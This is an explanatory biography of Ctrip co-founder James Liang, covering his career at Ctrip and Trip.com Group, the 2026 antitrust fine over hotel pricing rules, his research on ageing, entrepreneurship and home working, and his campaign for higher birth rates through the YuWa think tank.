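# James Liang: Ctrip co-founder and population economist

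## Education, Oracle and the building of Ctrip

James Liang (Liang Jianzhang, born in 1969) is a Chinese businessman and economist who co-founded the travel company Ctrip, now Trip.com Group, in 1999 and chairs its board. He has an economics doctorate from Stanford and a research post at Peking University, and he is China's best-known business advocate of higher birth rates. He is unusual in having both a large company's name and a doctorate behind him, which helps explain his audience. In 2016 The Beijing News counted more than 680,000 followers for his social-media account on population, compared with 80,000 for the one he kept for Ctrip.

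### Schooling and Oracle

According to The Beijing News, Liang won a prize at 13 in China's first national computing contest for secondary-school students, and at 15 he entered the gifted-youth class at Fudan University in Shanghai. Chinese universities set up these classes to put teenagers who were years ahead at school straight into university courses. The University of Science and Technology of China opened the first one in 1978, and Fudan followed in 1985, with Liang in its first intake. After a year he left for the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in the United States, where he finished a master's degree in computer science in 1989.

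Accounts of these years differ. Some short biographies give Liang only a master's from Georgia Tech. Trip.com Group's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and Boao Forum for Asia's *LIANG Jianzhang* (2016), a speaker's biography from a business and policy conference, also list a bachelor's degree from there. The annual report is the better evidence because the company files it with the US securities regulator and is accountable for its contents, though it implies that Liang took both degrees in about three years. The Beijing News also says he finished the master's at 21, but someone born in December 1969 would have been 19 for nearly all of 1989. Traditional Chinese reckoning, which counts a baby as one at birth and adds a year at each new year, would give 21, but the newspaper's ages for Fudan and the founding of Ctrip don't follow it.

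In 1991 Liang joined Oracle, the Californian database company. He told PhocusWire (2019), a travel-industry news site, that he started in research and development, saw on a visit to China how much was opening up there, and applied for a consulting job in the country. From 1997 to 1999 he ran Oracle China's enterprise resource planning (ERP) consulting division. ERP software keeps a company's accounts, purchasing, stock and orders in one database, so nobody has to retype a sales order for the warehouse or the bookkeepers. Installing it is as much a management job as a technical one, because consultants have to work out how a company runs before they can set up the software to match.

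Liang says this experience was essential to Ctrip. He is a founder speaking in hindsight, but his claim fits the company's early years, when it was a large telephone operation supported by good software.

### How early Ctrip made money

Liang and three partners founded Ctrip in Shanghai in June 1999, and the company began taking hotel and ticket bookings that October. Ji Qi was chief executive before Liang took over in 2000. China Daily reported in February 2026 that Fan Min became executive vice-president in 2000 and later chief operating officer. Neil Shen was chief financial officer from 2000 to October 2005 and also president from August 2003. He left both posts in 2005, the year he founded the venture-capital firm Sequoia China.

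Why travel? In Analyse Podcast's *Innovation and Heritage Are the Same Coin with James Liang* (2026), recorded when he was promoting a book, Liang recalled that China in 1999 had very little online or card payment and not much of a delivery network. Most kinds of e-commerce need both. A hotel room needs neither, and a booking could go like this:

1. The traveller rang Ctrip's free 24-hour number, or used its website, and chose a room, often at well below the published rate.
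2. Ctrip reserved the room with the hotel.
3. The traveller stayed there and paid the hotel directly.
4. The hotel paid Ctrip a commission, based on the value of the stay.

Ctrip acted as an agent and generally did not buy rooms in advance, so hotels bore the loss on unsold rooms. It had to collect payment from a couple of thousand hotels rather than from every guest, so it did not have to charge travellers who had no card.

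Ctrip's listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2003), reports that in the first nine months of 2003 the call centre handled about 70% of transactions and the websites the rest, while hotels brought in 85.8% of revenue and air tickets only 10.5%. Tickets may have lagged partly because they required payment and delivery, which Ctrip had to arrange through its own offices and outside agencies in more than 25 cities. Its customers were independent business and leisure travellers, whom Chinese travel agencies had tended to neglect in favour of tour groups. Three-, four- and five-star hotels accounted for about 95% of the hotel revenue. Low Chinese wages made a big call centre a cheap way to sell.

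Ctrip's revenue grew from 6.9 million yuan in 2000 to 105.3 million in 2002, and the company turned profitable in the first half of 2002. In the first nine months of 2003 it earned 29.2 million yuan on revenue of 111.3 million, although the SARS epidemic had disrupted travel that spring.

By then its larger outside shareholders included funds of the American investment firms Carlyle, IDG and Tiger. Foreign investment created a legal problem because China restricted foreign ownership of travel agencies, ticketing, advertising and internet content businesses. Ctrip therefore ran a small part of its operations through Chinese companies that Ji, Fan and another executive owned, and bound those companies to itself by contract.

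Ctrip listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 9 December 2003. The company and its existing shareholders sold 4.2 million American depositary shares, certificates that let US investors trade in a foreign company, at $18 each, for a total of $75.6 million. Each certificate represented two ordinary shares. Under the split planned in the prospectus, Ctrip itself would sell 2.7 million certificates and receive about $49 million before fees. The offer price was above the expected range of $14 to $16, and the certificates closed the day at $33.94. Renaissance Capital's *Chinese online travel portal Ctrip.com rises 89% in its market debut* (2003) called it the biggest first-day gain in three years. According to China Daily's *Online travel service gets boost* (2003), the shares on sale made up 28% of the company, which implies that all of Ctrip was worth roughly $270 million at the offer price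 and a little over $500 million at the close.

### Leaving, and coming back

Liang has served as chief executive, who runs the company day to day, and as chairman, who heads the board, sometimes holding both jobs at once. An executive chairman also works in the company. The dates below come from the *2025 Annual Report*, and the Boao biography confirms the months given for 2006 and 2013.

| Period | Post |
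|---|---|
| Since 1999 | Member of the board |
| 2000 to January 2006 | Chief executive |
| Since August 2003 | Chairman, now with the title of executive chairman |
| March 2013 to November 2016 | Chief executive again |

Liang handed the chief executive's post to Fan Min in 2006, a year earlier than The Beijing News reports, and went on to a doctorate at Stanford. He remained chairman throughout.

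What happened next was the smartphone. The fullest account is Liang's own, in the 2026 podcast, and the text needs some care: it is a machine transcript that runs the start of his answer into the host's question. In the misplaced lines the speaker talks about having stepped down to pursue a different career, so they are plainly Liang's. (The host's remark that Liang twice came back to the chief executive's job is a slip. He came back once.)

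Liang says Ctrip had won on the personal computer, was making good money, and saw no rival gaining on it. He calls this an illusion. The iPhone was coming, followed by cheaper Chinese phones. The host assumed that living in the San Francisco Bay Area had alerted him to mobile, but Liang said it hadn't, because he was immersed in academic work and wasn't following the business or the Chinese market closely. He noticed that rivals were innovating faster only after he was back in China and teaching. By 2013 the company's profits were suffering, and the board asked him to return.

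This is a frank statement from Liang, who was chairman at the time. It is also his own memory, more than a decade later, of a crisis that ended with his return, and it leaves out the managers' views at the time. In 2019 he had told PhocusWire that Ctrip launched its mobile app in early 2010, three years before he came back, so the company hadn't ignored phones. More likely it had an app but was still run like a call centre and website business, while competitors such as Qunar, a search engine for comparing travel prices, and eLong, a discounting hotel agency, made it easy for travellers to find a cheaper room elsewhere.

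Liang responded partly by competing on price. Ctrip spent heavily on discounts, accepted thinner profits and pushed customers towards its app. It also drew investment from the American travel group Priceline, now Booking Holdings, which agreed to invest $500 million in August 2014 and another $250 million in May 2015.

Liang then made deals that gave Ctrip stakes in two competitors. In May 2015 Ctrip bought a large stake in eLong from its American owner, Expedia. That October it swapped shares with the Chinese search company Baidu, taking about 45% of the votes in Qunar and giving Baidu about a quarter of Ctrip. Baidu still owned 7.3% of Trip.com Group at the latest count in the *2025 Annual Report*. eLong later merged into another agency, Tongcheng Travel. Liang stepped down as Tongcheng's co-chairman in November 2025 but remained a non-executive director.

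According to the Boao biography, Ctrip had about half of China's online travel market by March 2016. The Beijing News credited Liang with reversing the company's decline and making it the world's second most valuable online travel company. It's hard to say how much of this recovery came from better products, because Ctrip had also removed a good part of its competition by buying stakes in rivals.

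In November 2016, Ctrip agreed to pay £1.4 billion for Skyscanner, a flight-search company based in Scotland, to get a foothold outside China. Progress was slow at first, and in 2019 Liang told PhocusWire that Europe and the United States were still not a main focus. Ctrip moved to phones faster. Liang said in the same interview that mobile made up around 80% of transactions, and the company reported that it made up over 90% of orders in 2025.

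Liang handed the role of chief executive to Jane Sun in the same month as the Skyscanner deal. Sun had joined as chief financial officer in 2005 and had since been chief operating officer and co-president. Liang said in 2019 that Sun ran the company, including planning, operations and staff, while he, as chairman, concentrated on innovation, technology, international expansion, investments and alliances.

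Under this arrangement the company, renamed Trip.com Group in 2019, reached revenue of 62.5 billion yuan in 2025 and had 43,574 employees at year-end. The annual report puts Liang's holding at 6.5%. Nearly four fifths of the holding is options, or rights to buy shares at a set price, and a trust for him and his family holds more than half of the holding. The co-founders may also appoint three directors if a majority of the independent directors approve.

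### The 2026 antitrust penalty

Hotel commissions are still central to the business. Accommodation brought in 26.1 billion yuan in 2025, 42% of revenue, nearly all of it commission from hotels. Hotels now have more to lose by falling out with the company than they did in 2003. On 25 July 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation ruled that Trip.com Group had been abusing a dominant position in online hotel booking since 2020.

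The regulator had opened its investigation in January, after what Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) described as multiple complaints during 2025. The law firm briefing Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026) gives the fullest English account of the decision. Trip.com Group had more than half of the market from 2020 to 2025, measured by either transaction value or revenue, and it sorted hotels into tiers with different obligations:

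- "Special" hotels got more traffic and other benefits, and in return could not offer rooms on competing online platforms.
- "Gold" hotels had to give Trip.com a better price than they gave its competitors. In its Chinese-language briefing, Slaughter and May put the required gap at 20 yuan or at least 5% of the room price, and more in some regions.
- Hotels with no label could not charge less on a rival platform than they did on Trip.com.

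The regulator went through technical documents and program code and found exclusivity in the way the platform worked, though it was not always in the contract. Software monitored prices on other sites, and when it found a lower one, Trip.com could cut the hotel's price in its own system without the hotel's consent. Hotels that resisted could drop in the search rankings or lose their deposits, and the company removed some from the platform.

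Trip.com Group argued that travellers gained from the low prices, and that without lowest-price rules hotels would free-ride by letting Trip.com pay for the marketing that brought in guests, then offering lower prices elsewhere. Free-riding is a real problem for booking sites, but a lowest-price rule also takes away a new competitor's best way to win customers. If a rival platform charges hotels half the commission, the hotels would like to pass on some of the saving through cheaper rooms, but the rule prevents this. Travellers then have no reason to switch, and Trip.com can keep charging the higher commission. The regulator rejected the company's defence on similar grounds, holding that consumer welfare depends on more than short-term prices and that the rules distorted competition between platforms.

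There is little testimony about what this cost hotels. *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times on the day of the ruling, reports one homestay owner's complaint. The owner, in Dali in south-west China, said commission had risen from about 10% to more than 25% on some rooms, leaving a net margin under 5%.

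The regulator fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated another 1.658 billion, for a total of 5.179 billion yuan (about $765 million). It also ordered the company to refund some 122 million yuan taken from hotels' deposits. The fine was 7.5% of the company's 2025 domestic sales, which *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (Chen, 2026) puts at 46.958 billion yuan. In 2021 the regulator fined the shopping company Alibaba 4% of its sales and the delivery company Meituan 3%. Trip.com's rate is therefore the highest yet in a Chinese platform case, although Alibaba's fine of 18.2 billion yuan remains the largest. The fine and confiscation together equal about a third of Trip.com Group's 2025 operating profit.

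The confiscated money was commission on bookings where Trip.com had lowered the hotel's price. Slaughter and May note that this is debatable, since some of those guests would have booked anyway. But the regulator confiscated nothing for the exclusive deals, because it could not work out which bookings they had produced.

The company did not contest the ruling in public. In a release, *Trip.com Group Sincerely Accepts Administrative Penalty Decision* (2026), it promised to put things right. It followed with a plan of 19 measures, which include ending the exclusive deals and the lowest-price rule and removing the price-adjustment tools. Before the decision, an association of guesthouses in Yunnan province had said it intended to sue, and US shareholders had already brought a class action after the investigation opened, according to Travolution's *China fines Trip.com Group 5.2BN Yuan for hotel-booking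 monopoly*.

The public record doesn't show whether Liang designed the hotel rules, approved them or argued against them. He was chairman for the whole period the ruling covers, and the transcript of the *Trip.com Group 2026 Quarter 1 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) shows him taking part as executive chairman while the investigation was still open. But Slaughter and May's account of the decision names no executive, and the company's release does not mention him. Sun was chief executive throughout, and the *2025 Annual Report* puts the accommodation business under the chief operating officer, Xing Xiong. Two of Liang's co-founders, Fan and Ji, left the board in February 2026, about six weeks after the investigation began, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection. It would be surprising if Liang, whose duties as chairman included technology and innovation, knew nothing about the pricing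 tools, and he shares the board's responsibility for what the company did.

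## The Stanford doctorate and the research that followed

Liang went back to university in 2007, aged 37, the year after he stepped down as Ctrip's chief executive. He told The Beijing News that he had to relearn mathematics he had learned more than 20 years earlier. He took about a third more courses than his classmates, and his subjects included the link between birth rates and the economy. He said his classmates had come for a degree, while he was there for the subject and didn't mind failing an exam.

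Liang's (2011) thesis, *Essays on human capital and entrepreneurship*, is about what skilled workers earn in a fast-developing country and has little to do with population. The first chapter is a model in which recent graduates' wages can fall even while demand for skilled workers rises. In the second, he finds this pattern in Chinese data, where pay fell for recent graduates and rose for experienced ones. The last two are models of how trade with a developed country, and catching up with its technology, increase the pay-off to skill.

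Accounts of Liang's education often mention Gary Becker, the Nobel laureate who applied economics to family size and workplace training. A lecture notice from Peking University's National School of Development, *人口结构与企业家精神* (2018) ("Population structure and entrepreneurship"), says Liang studied under Becker and Edward Lazear, a labour economist at Stanford's business school. Stanford's thesis record lists Lazear as the main adviser, with John Roberts and Kathryn Shaw, and does not mention Becker. Becker may well have taught Liang and certainly influenced his later work, but he did not formally supervise the doctorate.

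According to The Beijing News, Liang became a professor at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management in 2012. He told Analyse Podcast that he taught economics at the university for at least a year before Ctrip's board called him back in 2013. His title at Guanghua is research professor of economics, but the university's profiles don't describe his duties. He also has an adjunct post at the university's National School of Development, whose faculty page, *James Liang*, lists three co-authored journal articles among his major publications. That is a small output for a full-time academic, but the journals are among the most selective in the world.

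### The queue for senior jobs

Liang's main piece of population research is *Demographics and Entrepreneurship* (2018), an article written with Lazear and Hui Wang of Peking University. They argue that founding a company takes creativity, which they assume declines with age, and business skill, which people acquire in jobs where they make decisions. In an old workforce, older people hold most of those jobs, so younger people wait longer to get them, learn later and start fewer companies.

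The working-paper version, Liang, Wang and Lazear (2014), gives the mathematics. Let *a* be age, on a scale from 0 at 20 to 1 at 65. Let *r* be the rate at which the workforce is shrinking: above zero if each new generation is smaller than the last, below zero if it is larger. The share of the workforce younger than a given person, which the authors call that person's rank, is then

F(a, r) = (e^(ra) − 1) / (e^r − 1)

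and the proportion of people of that age who start a business is

E(a, r) = P( V( H( F(a, r) ), Q(a) ) )

The second formula is easiest to read from the inside out. H turns rank into business skill. Q is creativity, which falls with age. V combines skill and creativity into the value of a person's business ideas compared with their current wage. P is the chance that, once luck is factored in, an idea is worth leaving the job for.

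The authors fitted *r* to real countries in 2010. Uganda, at the young extreme, came out at −2.18 and Japan, at the old extreme, at 0.22. They leave the exact shapes of H, Q, V and P open, so a worked example has to make some up. Suppose creativity falls in a straight line from 1 at age 20 to 0 at age 65, and multiply it by rank to get a founding score:

| Age | Rank, young workforce (Uganda) | Rank, old workforce (Japan) | Creativity | Score, young | Score, old |
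|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 35 | 58% | 31% | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 86% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 97% | 88% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A 35-year-old in the old workforce is as creative as one in the young workforce but has far fewer people below them. They will be about 47 before they outrank 58% of the workforce, and by then they will have lost much of their creativity. The score is lower in the old workforce at every age, and the gap in this table is widest at 35.

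This separates the theory from the simpler idea that young people start more companies. Under that idea, an old country would have fewer founders only because it had fewer young people, and its 35-year-olds would be as likely to start a business as 35-year-olds elsewhere.

The model assumes that seniority follows age and that every firm has the same age mix as the country. Japan in the late twentieth century comes fairly close to this. Liang and colleagues cite figures showing that under-35s made up 32% of manager-grade workers there in 1976 and 16% in 1994. A new company full of people in their twenties, in a country that promotes on merit, would avoid much of the problem. Liang's own career fits the theory, since he was running a division of Oracle China in his late twenties and co-founded Ctrip at 29.

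### Testing it on 82 countries

The data came from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey that asks adults whether they are starting or running a business. Liang and colleagues used answers from about 1.3 million people in 82 countries, collected over roughly the first decade of the 21st century. They defined founders as people who owned and managed a business that paid wages and was no more than 42 months old.

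Countries with older populations had lower founding rates. A median age one standard deviation higher (3.5 years, among people aged 20 to 64) was associated with a founding rate 2.5 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average rate of about 6%. The fitted rates for 2010 were 2.3% for Japan, 3.7% for the United States and 12% for Uganda.

People in older countries were also less likely to be founders at virtually every age, as the theory requires. The countries' age structures explained 23% of the variation in founding rates between groups, while people's own ages explained 9%. Liang and colleagues conclude that blocked careers matter more than the number of young people.

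Entrepreneurship is unlikely to have determined the age of a country's workforce, because the births that shaped that workforce happened decades before anyone in it founded a company. A bigger concern is that countries with older populations differ from younger ones in many other ways. Liang and colleagues still found the relationship between age and entrepreneurship after controlling for income, recent growth, higher education, the cost of registering a business and property rights. They also found it when they compared each country with itself over time, although that estimate was less precise. The relationship was weaker among the OECD's mostly rich members, and it was not statistically significant in the raw 2010 figures for those countries.

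But the survey has no data on promotions or creativity, and the authors say they have no direct evidence for their mechanism. Their own formula gives another reason for caution. With the values for Japan and the United States, it shows a worker's rank differing between the two countries by no more than about four percentage points at any age, yet the fitted American founding rate is 61% higher. Rank would need to have an enormous influence on business skill to produce that gap alone. The age variable probably also reflects other things, such as how employers treat people who leave or how a society treats people who fail.

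The rate at which people start businesses is also an imperfect measure of innovation. Uganda's rate is high, but that doesn't make it more innovative than Japan. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by looking separately at founders who planned to hire more than five or ten people, or who offered a new product or service, and they got similar results. But these measures still rely on founders' own descriptions of young businesses, which give little indication of which ones went on to change an industry.

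### Fewer births, higher output per worker

In June 2026, MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor and their colleagues published a finding less convenient for Liang. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* found, in seven decades of data, that lower birth rates went with faster growth in output per working-age adult.

Their main comparison relates the 1950 birth rates of 107 countries to economic growth between 1970 and 2020, when people born around 1950 were of working age. They used birth rates from 20 years before the growth period because later growth can't have affected them. A country's current population is partly a result of its growth, since a booming economy attracts migrants and helps people live longer. They also held constant each country's starting income and its starting numbers of younger and older workers.

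One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per adult aged 20 to 70 by 2020. Total output hardly differed, so smaller workforces produced about as much as larger ones.

The country result is weaker than it sounds. When the researchers controlled for education, urbanisation and world region together, the effect shrank almost to nothing, with a wide margin of error. Their American evidence is firmer. Across 722 local labour markets, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with wages about 16% higher by 2020, after adjusting for changes in who was working. About half of that effect remained with every control included.

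Acemoglu and colleagues think the explanation is technology. When young workers are scarce, firms have more reason to buy or invent machines that do their work. This raises total output only if the gain from the extra technology outweighs the loss from having fewer workers, which their model allows but does not guarantee. In the data, countries with lower birth rates had faster productivity growth and exported relatively more high-tech goods. A larger share of their patents was in computing and communications, and in industries that use a lot of labour. Automation patents showed the same pattern, but the effect was statistically significant only in the first decade.

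A separate test used deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths fell mostly on young men, while civilian deaths were spread across ages. Among 31 countries, losing 1% of the population as soldiers was associated with about 9% higher income per person in 1985. Losing 1% as civilians was associated with nearly 4% lower income, though that figure could easily be due to chance. The researchers take this as a sign that a shortage of young workers matters more than a smaller population. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and the war destroyed some countries while sparing others.

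The Fortune article *China's birth rate just hit its lowest point since 1949* (Gordon, 2026) contrasts this research with Liang's view that a shrinking population will innovate less. Gordon interviewed Liang before the paper came out, so the article doesn't include Liang's response to it.

The two findings can both be true because Liang and colleagues counted founders, while Acemoglu and colleagues measured output and wages. An ageing country could have fewer start-ups while its established companies installed robots and became more productive. Japan could have very good factories despite its weakness in new technology companies.

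The disagreement is about the effect on growth. Liang and colleagues open their 2018 article by claiming that few people doubt entrepreneurship's role in growth, and suggest that a lack of founders may explain Japan's stagnation after 1991. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the article and reply that, if ageing does reduce entrepreneurship, something stronger has outweighed the damage. They have the stronger argument on the historical record, because they measured growth and Liang and colleagues did not. Anyone who argues that having fewer founders makes a country poorer now has to explain why that effect has not appeared in seven decades of data.

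Liang could still be right. Output per working-age adult leaves out the cost of supporting people over 70, whose numbers grow as a country ages. The patent results cover only the share of patents for labour-saving technology, so they don't show whether low-birth countries invented more overall. A country with few births can also use technology invented elsewhere. If births fall everywhere, there may be less of it to borrow, and a comparison between countries wouldn't show that loss.

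The future may also differ from the past. China now has 0.63 births a year per 100 people, compared with a world average of 3.78 in 1950. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that ageing as fast as China's is outside the range of their evidence.

### Two experiments on Ctrip's staff

Liang's other two studies, both led by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, provide stronger evidence because the researchers could randomly assign people to different working arrangements.

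The first study came about because office rents in Shanghai were rising and Ctrip's call-centre staff kept leaving. Managers thought that working from home might help with both problems, but feared that people would slack off. *Does Working from Home Work?*, by Bloom, Liang and colleagues (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2015), describes the trial that followed. The second study, *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, by Bloom, Han and Liang (Nature, 2024), tested hybrid work, in which people work some days at home and the rest in the office.

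| | Call-centre trial | Hybrid trial |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 249 qualified volunteers in Shanghai | 1,612 employees |
| Assignment | Even-numbered birthdays worked at home, odd-numbered in the office | Random |
| Length | Nine months | Six months, in 2021–2022 |
| Days at home | Four a week | Two a week |
| Output | Up 13% | No loss found |
| Resignations | Down by half | Down by a third |
| Promotion | About 50% less likely for the same performance | No significant difference in the next two years |

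In the call-centre trial, Ctrip asked 996 people whether they wanted to work at home, and 503 were interested. To qualify, they needed six months in the job, broadband and a private room. The home and office groups then did the same work on the same equipment, under the same pay system, and received calls and orders from the same central server.

About nine percentage points of the 13% gain came from more minutes on the job, since home workers took fewer breaks and less sick leave. The other four came from handling more calls per minute, which staff attributed to quieter surroundings. Quality did not fall. Bloom and colleagues also checked whether the office group had become demoralised after not being chosen to work from home. They compared it with a call centre in another city and found no sign of this. Ctrip saved about $2,000 a year for each home worker, around two thirds of it in office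 space.

Then Ctrip offered home working to the whole company and let people in the trial choose again. More than half changed their minds. Everyone in the office group had originally volunteered to work at home, but two thirds now chose to stay in the office, and half of the home group came back. Many said working at home was lonely. People who had done badly at home were especially likely to return, and the gain among those working at home rose to 22%. Much of the benefit depended on letting people find out what suited them, so a company that ordered everyone home could expect a smaller gain.

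These call-centre workers earned about half their pay through performance bonuses, and their output was easy to count. The hybrid trial tested a milder arrangement on a broader group. According to Stanford University's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024), hybrid staff were as productive as their office-based colleagues, and the company estimated that lower turnover saved it millions of dollars. Resignations fell most among women, non-managers and people with long commutes.

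The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that an earlier version of the study found hybrid staff worked about 80 minutes less on home days and about 30 minutes more on their other working days and at weekends. The promotion figure comes from the British Psychological Society's *Hybrid workers are more satisfied, quit less than onsite workers*, which also cautions that one digitally focused company may not be typical. The promotion penalty from the first trial may have disappeared because hybrid staff still saw their managers three days a week, but the two groups did different jobs about a decade apart, so the trials can't show whether that was the reason.

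### Author and employer

In both trials Liang studied employees of his own company. During the first he was a Stanford doctoral student and Ctrip's non-executive chairman, and by the time the article came out he was chief executive again. Bloom and colleagues disclosed this and added that Ctrip had not funded the research, nobody had screened the results before publication, and no other author had a financial tie to the company. By the hybrid trial Liang was executive chairman, and so more involved in running the company than he had been during the first.

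The research exists in large part because of Liang's position at Ctrip. Few companies let economists decide by birthday who works from home, and Bloom and colleagues credit Liang's role for their unusual access to data and to managers' thinking. His role also creates risks, because a company chooses which of its policies to open to researchers, and Ctrip stood to save money if home working succeeded.

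Random assignment deals with part of this, because Liang could not steer the best workers into the home group. The first article also reported an unwelcome result, the promotion penalty. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, offers the data for download in its record *Evaluating the Impact of Working from Home on Productivity and Work-Life Balance*, so other economists can check the calculations.

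Some of the outcomes are also much harder to influence than others. Resignations are a matter of record, and the call centre's computers logged the calls. Performance reviews and promotions depend on managers' judgement, and in the hybrid trial those managers worked for a company that one of the authors chaired. This doesn't mean that anyone skewed a review, but it makes the finding that hybrid work doesn't harm performance less reliable than the finding that it helps retain staff. It would be good to see the performance result repeated at a company with no author on its board.

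Trip.com Group adopted hybrid work across the company in 2022, according to a profile from Peking University's National School of Development. In the 2026 podcast, Liang said that two days a week in the office would be "more than enough" if colleagues coordinated their meetings. That goes further than the evidence from the trial, in which hybrid staff came in three days a week.

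## The population campaign and the YuWa think tank

Liang started campaigning in public in 2012, a year after he finished his doctorate. China still limited many couples to one child and fined those who broke the rules. He and Li Jianxin, a sociologist at Peking University, published *Too Many People in China?*, a book arguing that the country was not overpopulated. That July, they and three others petitioned the National People's Congress, China's legislature, to rewrite the family planning law.

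### The petition and what followed

The petition, which China Aid published in English as *A Citizens’ Proposal to Begin as Soon as Possible a Complete Revision*, is mostly a legal argument. The petitioners argued that couples shouldn't need approval to have a child, because China's constitution had committed the state to respecting human rights since 2004. Provinces wrote their own rules on second children, so a couple's rights depended on where they were registered. The petitioners wanted to abolish the fines for unapproved births, stop employers from punishing the parents, and ban forced abortion. Ten more scholars signed, six of them from law schools.

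They had chosen their timing deliberately. In June, photographs had spread online of Feng Jianmei, a 23-year-old whom officials had forced to abort a seven-month pregnancy. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Another High-Profile Call to Revisit China’s One-Child Rule* (2012), she and her husband had failed to pay a 40,000 yuan fine. Liang told the newspaper that he wanted to dismantle the whole system, while others were proposing a two-child limit. He did not expect quick change. His interest had begun with research showing that young people dominate innovation, which became the basis for his later model of ageing and entrepreneurship.

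China announced in 2015 that all couples could have two children, and it raised the limit to three in 2021. Since January 2025 the state has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. These changes moved policy toward what Liang advocated, but there is little evidence that he caused them. In *Demographer James Liang on China's extremely low fertility*, Liang (2023) claimed only that "some of our calls" had been adopted over time, and his example was a draft subsidy scheme in Shenzhen.

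Many others were making the same case. Researchers at a government-affiliated think tank had called for a rethink two days before the 2012 petition. In *Demographic Challenge*, Xiao (2012) quoted the demographer Gu Baochang as saying that the only question left was how to adjust the policy. The government's own census put the total fertility rate at 1.18 in 2010. This rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at the birth rates of a given year. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1, the replacement level, to keep its size.

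Something similar happened in October 2026. On the 14th, Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, published Liang's column *中国如何维持800万的出生人口* ("How can China keep births at 8 million?"). Nine days later, Premier Li Qiang chaired a cabinet meeting that promised to try to stabilise the number of births, according to Yicai (2026), another business outlet. Liang and the cabinet were probably reacting to the same bad figures.

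He may have had more effect on public opinion, given his large following on the social network Weibo. In 2022 Weibo suspended his account after he criticised China's zero-COVID policy, which used lockdowns and mass testing to stamp out every outbreak. He continued to publish on WeChat, another Chinese platform.

### The forecasts

Liang and his colleagues were right about the direction of births. In 2019 his fellow petitioner Huang Wenzheng predicted that births would drop below 10 million a year within a decade, according to an interview with Huang in the magazine Nanfengchuang (2026). There were 14.7 million births in 2019, by the official count in BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), and 9.56 million in 2022, three years after Huang's prediction.

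The South China Morning Post's *China's population to peak in 2021* (2021) reported Liang's own view that China's total population had peaked that year. Official figures show a rise of 480,000 in 2021 and a fall of 850,000 in 2022, so he was right, although growth had nearly stopped by the time he said it.

Other forecasters did much worse. Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, points out that a projection made when China ended the one-child policy put births in 2025 at 14.33 million. The count was 7.92 million. But the speed of the fall surprised Liang too, and in 2023 he called the 2022 figure worse than even the most pessimistic estimates.

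### YuWa

Liang now does much of this work through YuWa Population Research, a Chinese think tank. In *2026: 130 Years of Chinese Historical Population Change Report*, Cowhig (2026) credits Liang and the economist Ren Zeping with starting it around 2021–2022. YuWa was operating by December 2021, when it published a population forecast. Ren co-wrote its early reports.

A 2025 recruitment notice listed Li Hua, founder of the online brokerage Futu, as chairman of the governing board and Liang as vice-chairman. Huang is executive director and chief researcher. YuWa describes itself as a public-interest institution, but it is unclear who pays for it. Cowhig's link to one of its 2026 reports leads to a Ctrip file server, which suggests the company provides at least some help in kind.

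YuWa publishes on population history, childcare, fertility treatment and the cost of children. Some of this is ordinary research, such as its history of births since 1895, which combines seven censuses with hundreds of life tables (tables of the chance of dying at each age). YuWa estimated 8.05 million births in 2025, close to the official figure. Many of its other reports end with policy proposals, and Liang's column page at Caixin carries summaries of them beside his own articles and interviews with parents of large families. YuWa is a campaigning organisation with a research staff, and its numbers are best read with that in mind.

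### What a child costs

YuWa's most quoted number is its estimate of the cost of raising a child. In *中国生育成本报告2026* ("China childbearing cost report 2026"), it puts the average cost to age 18 at 578,800 yuan. The average is 713,000 yuan in urban areas and 392,000 yuan in rural areas.

The researchers started with the China Family Panel Studies, a survey that follows households over time. They modelled spending by category and by the child's age, and combined the results with official statistics. Some spending, such as rent, isn't for any one person, so they divided family living costs among the members, weighted by age. This gave 2,543.84 yuan a month per child in 2024.

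The urban and rural totals are their monthly figures multiplied by 228 months, which covers one year of preparation and pregnancy and 18 years after birth. The same calculation for the national figure gives about 580,000 yuan, slightly more than the published total of 578,800. Dividing the published total by 2024 GDP per person, about 95,500 yuan, gives the headline ratio of 6.06.

The 578,800 yuan figure is an accounting share, so a family with one child fewer would not save that much. YuWa also estimated how much a household's spending rises when it adds a child. The increase was only 43% of that figure, or 253,000 yuan over the whole period according to Caixin's *China’s Child-Rearing Bill Is Steep but Extra Children Cost Less, Report Says* (2026). This lower figure understates the sacrifice, because parents partly pay for a child by spending less on restaurants, shopping and entertainment.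 Both figures leave out lost earnings and unpaid time, which YuWa discusses separately and which may be the largest cost for a well-paid mother.

According to Caixin, a second child adds 71.5% as much spending as the first, a third 61%, and a fourth or later child 37%. Hand-me-down clothes and shared rooms explain part of the drop. Couples with four children are rare in China and may live differently, so a couple with one child might not see their own costs fall in the same way.

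The international ranking is weaker. YuWa puts China second to South Korea, whose figure is 7.79 times GDP per person, and well above the United States, at 4.11. Both foreign figures also appear in YuWa's *中国生育成本报告* (2022), which dates the Korean one to 2013 and the American one to 2015. They come from different bodies using different methods, and YuWa warned in 2022 that the comparison was only a rough guide. A low ratio also doesn't guarantee more births. Singapore's ratio was 2.1, but its fertility rate was about 1.1. YuWa replied that Singapore is really a city, and that Shanghai and Beijing had even lower fertility rates.

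China Daily reported that China's ratio fell from 6.9 in the 2022 edition to 6.3 in the 2024 edition. It is now 6.06. YuWa changed its method, so the drop doesn't show that raising children has become cheaper. The 2022 edition added rough allowances, such as 12,000 yuan a year for kindergarten, to average spending per person.

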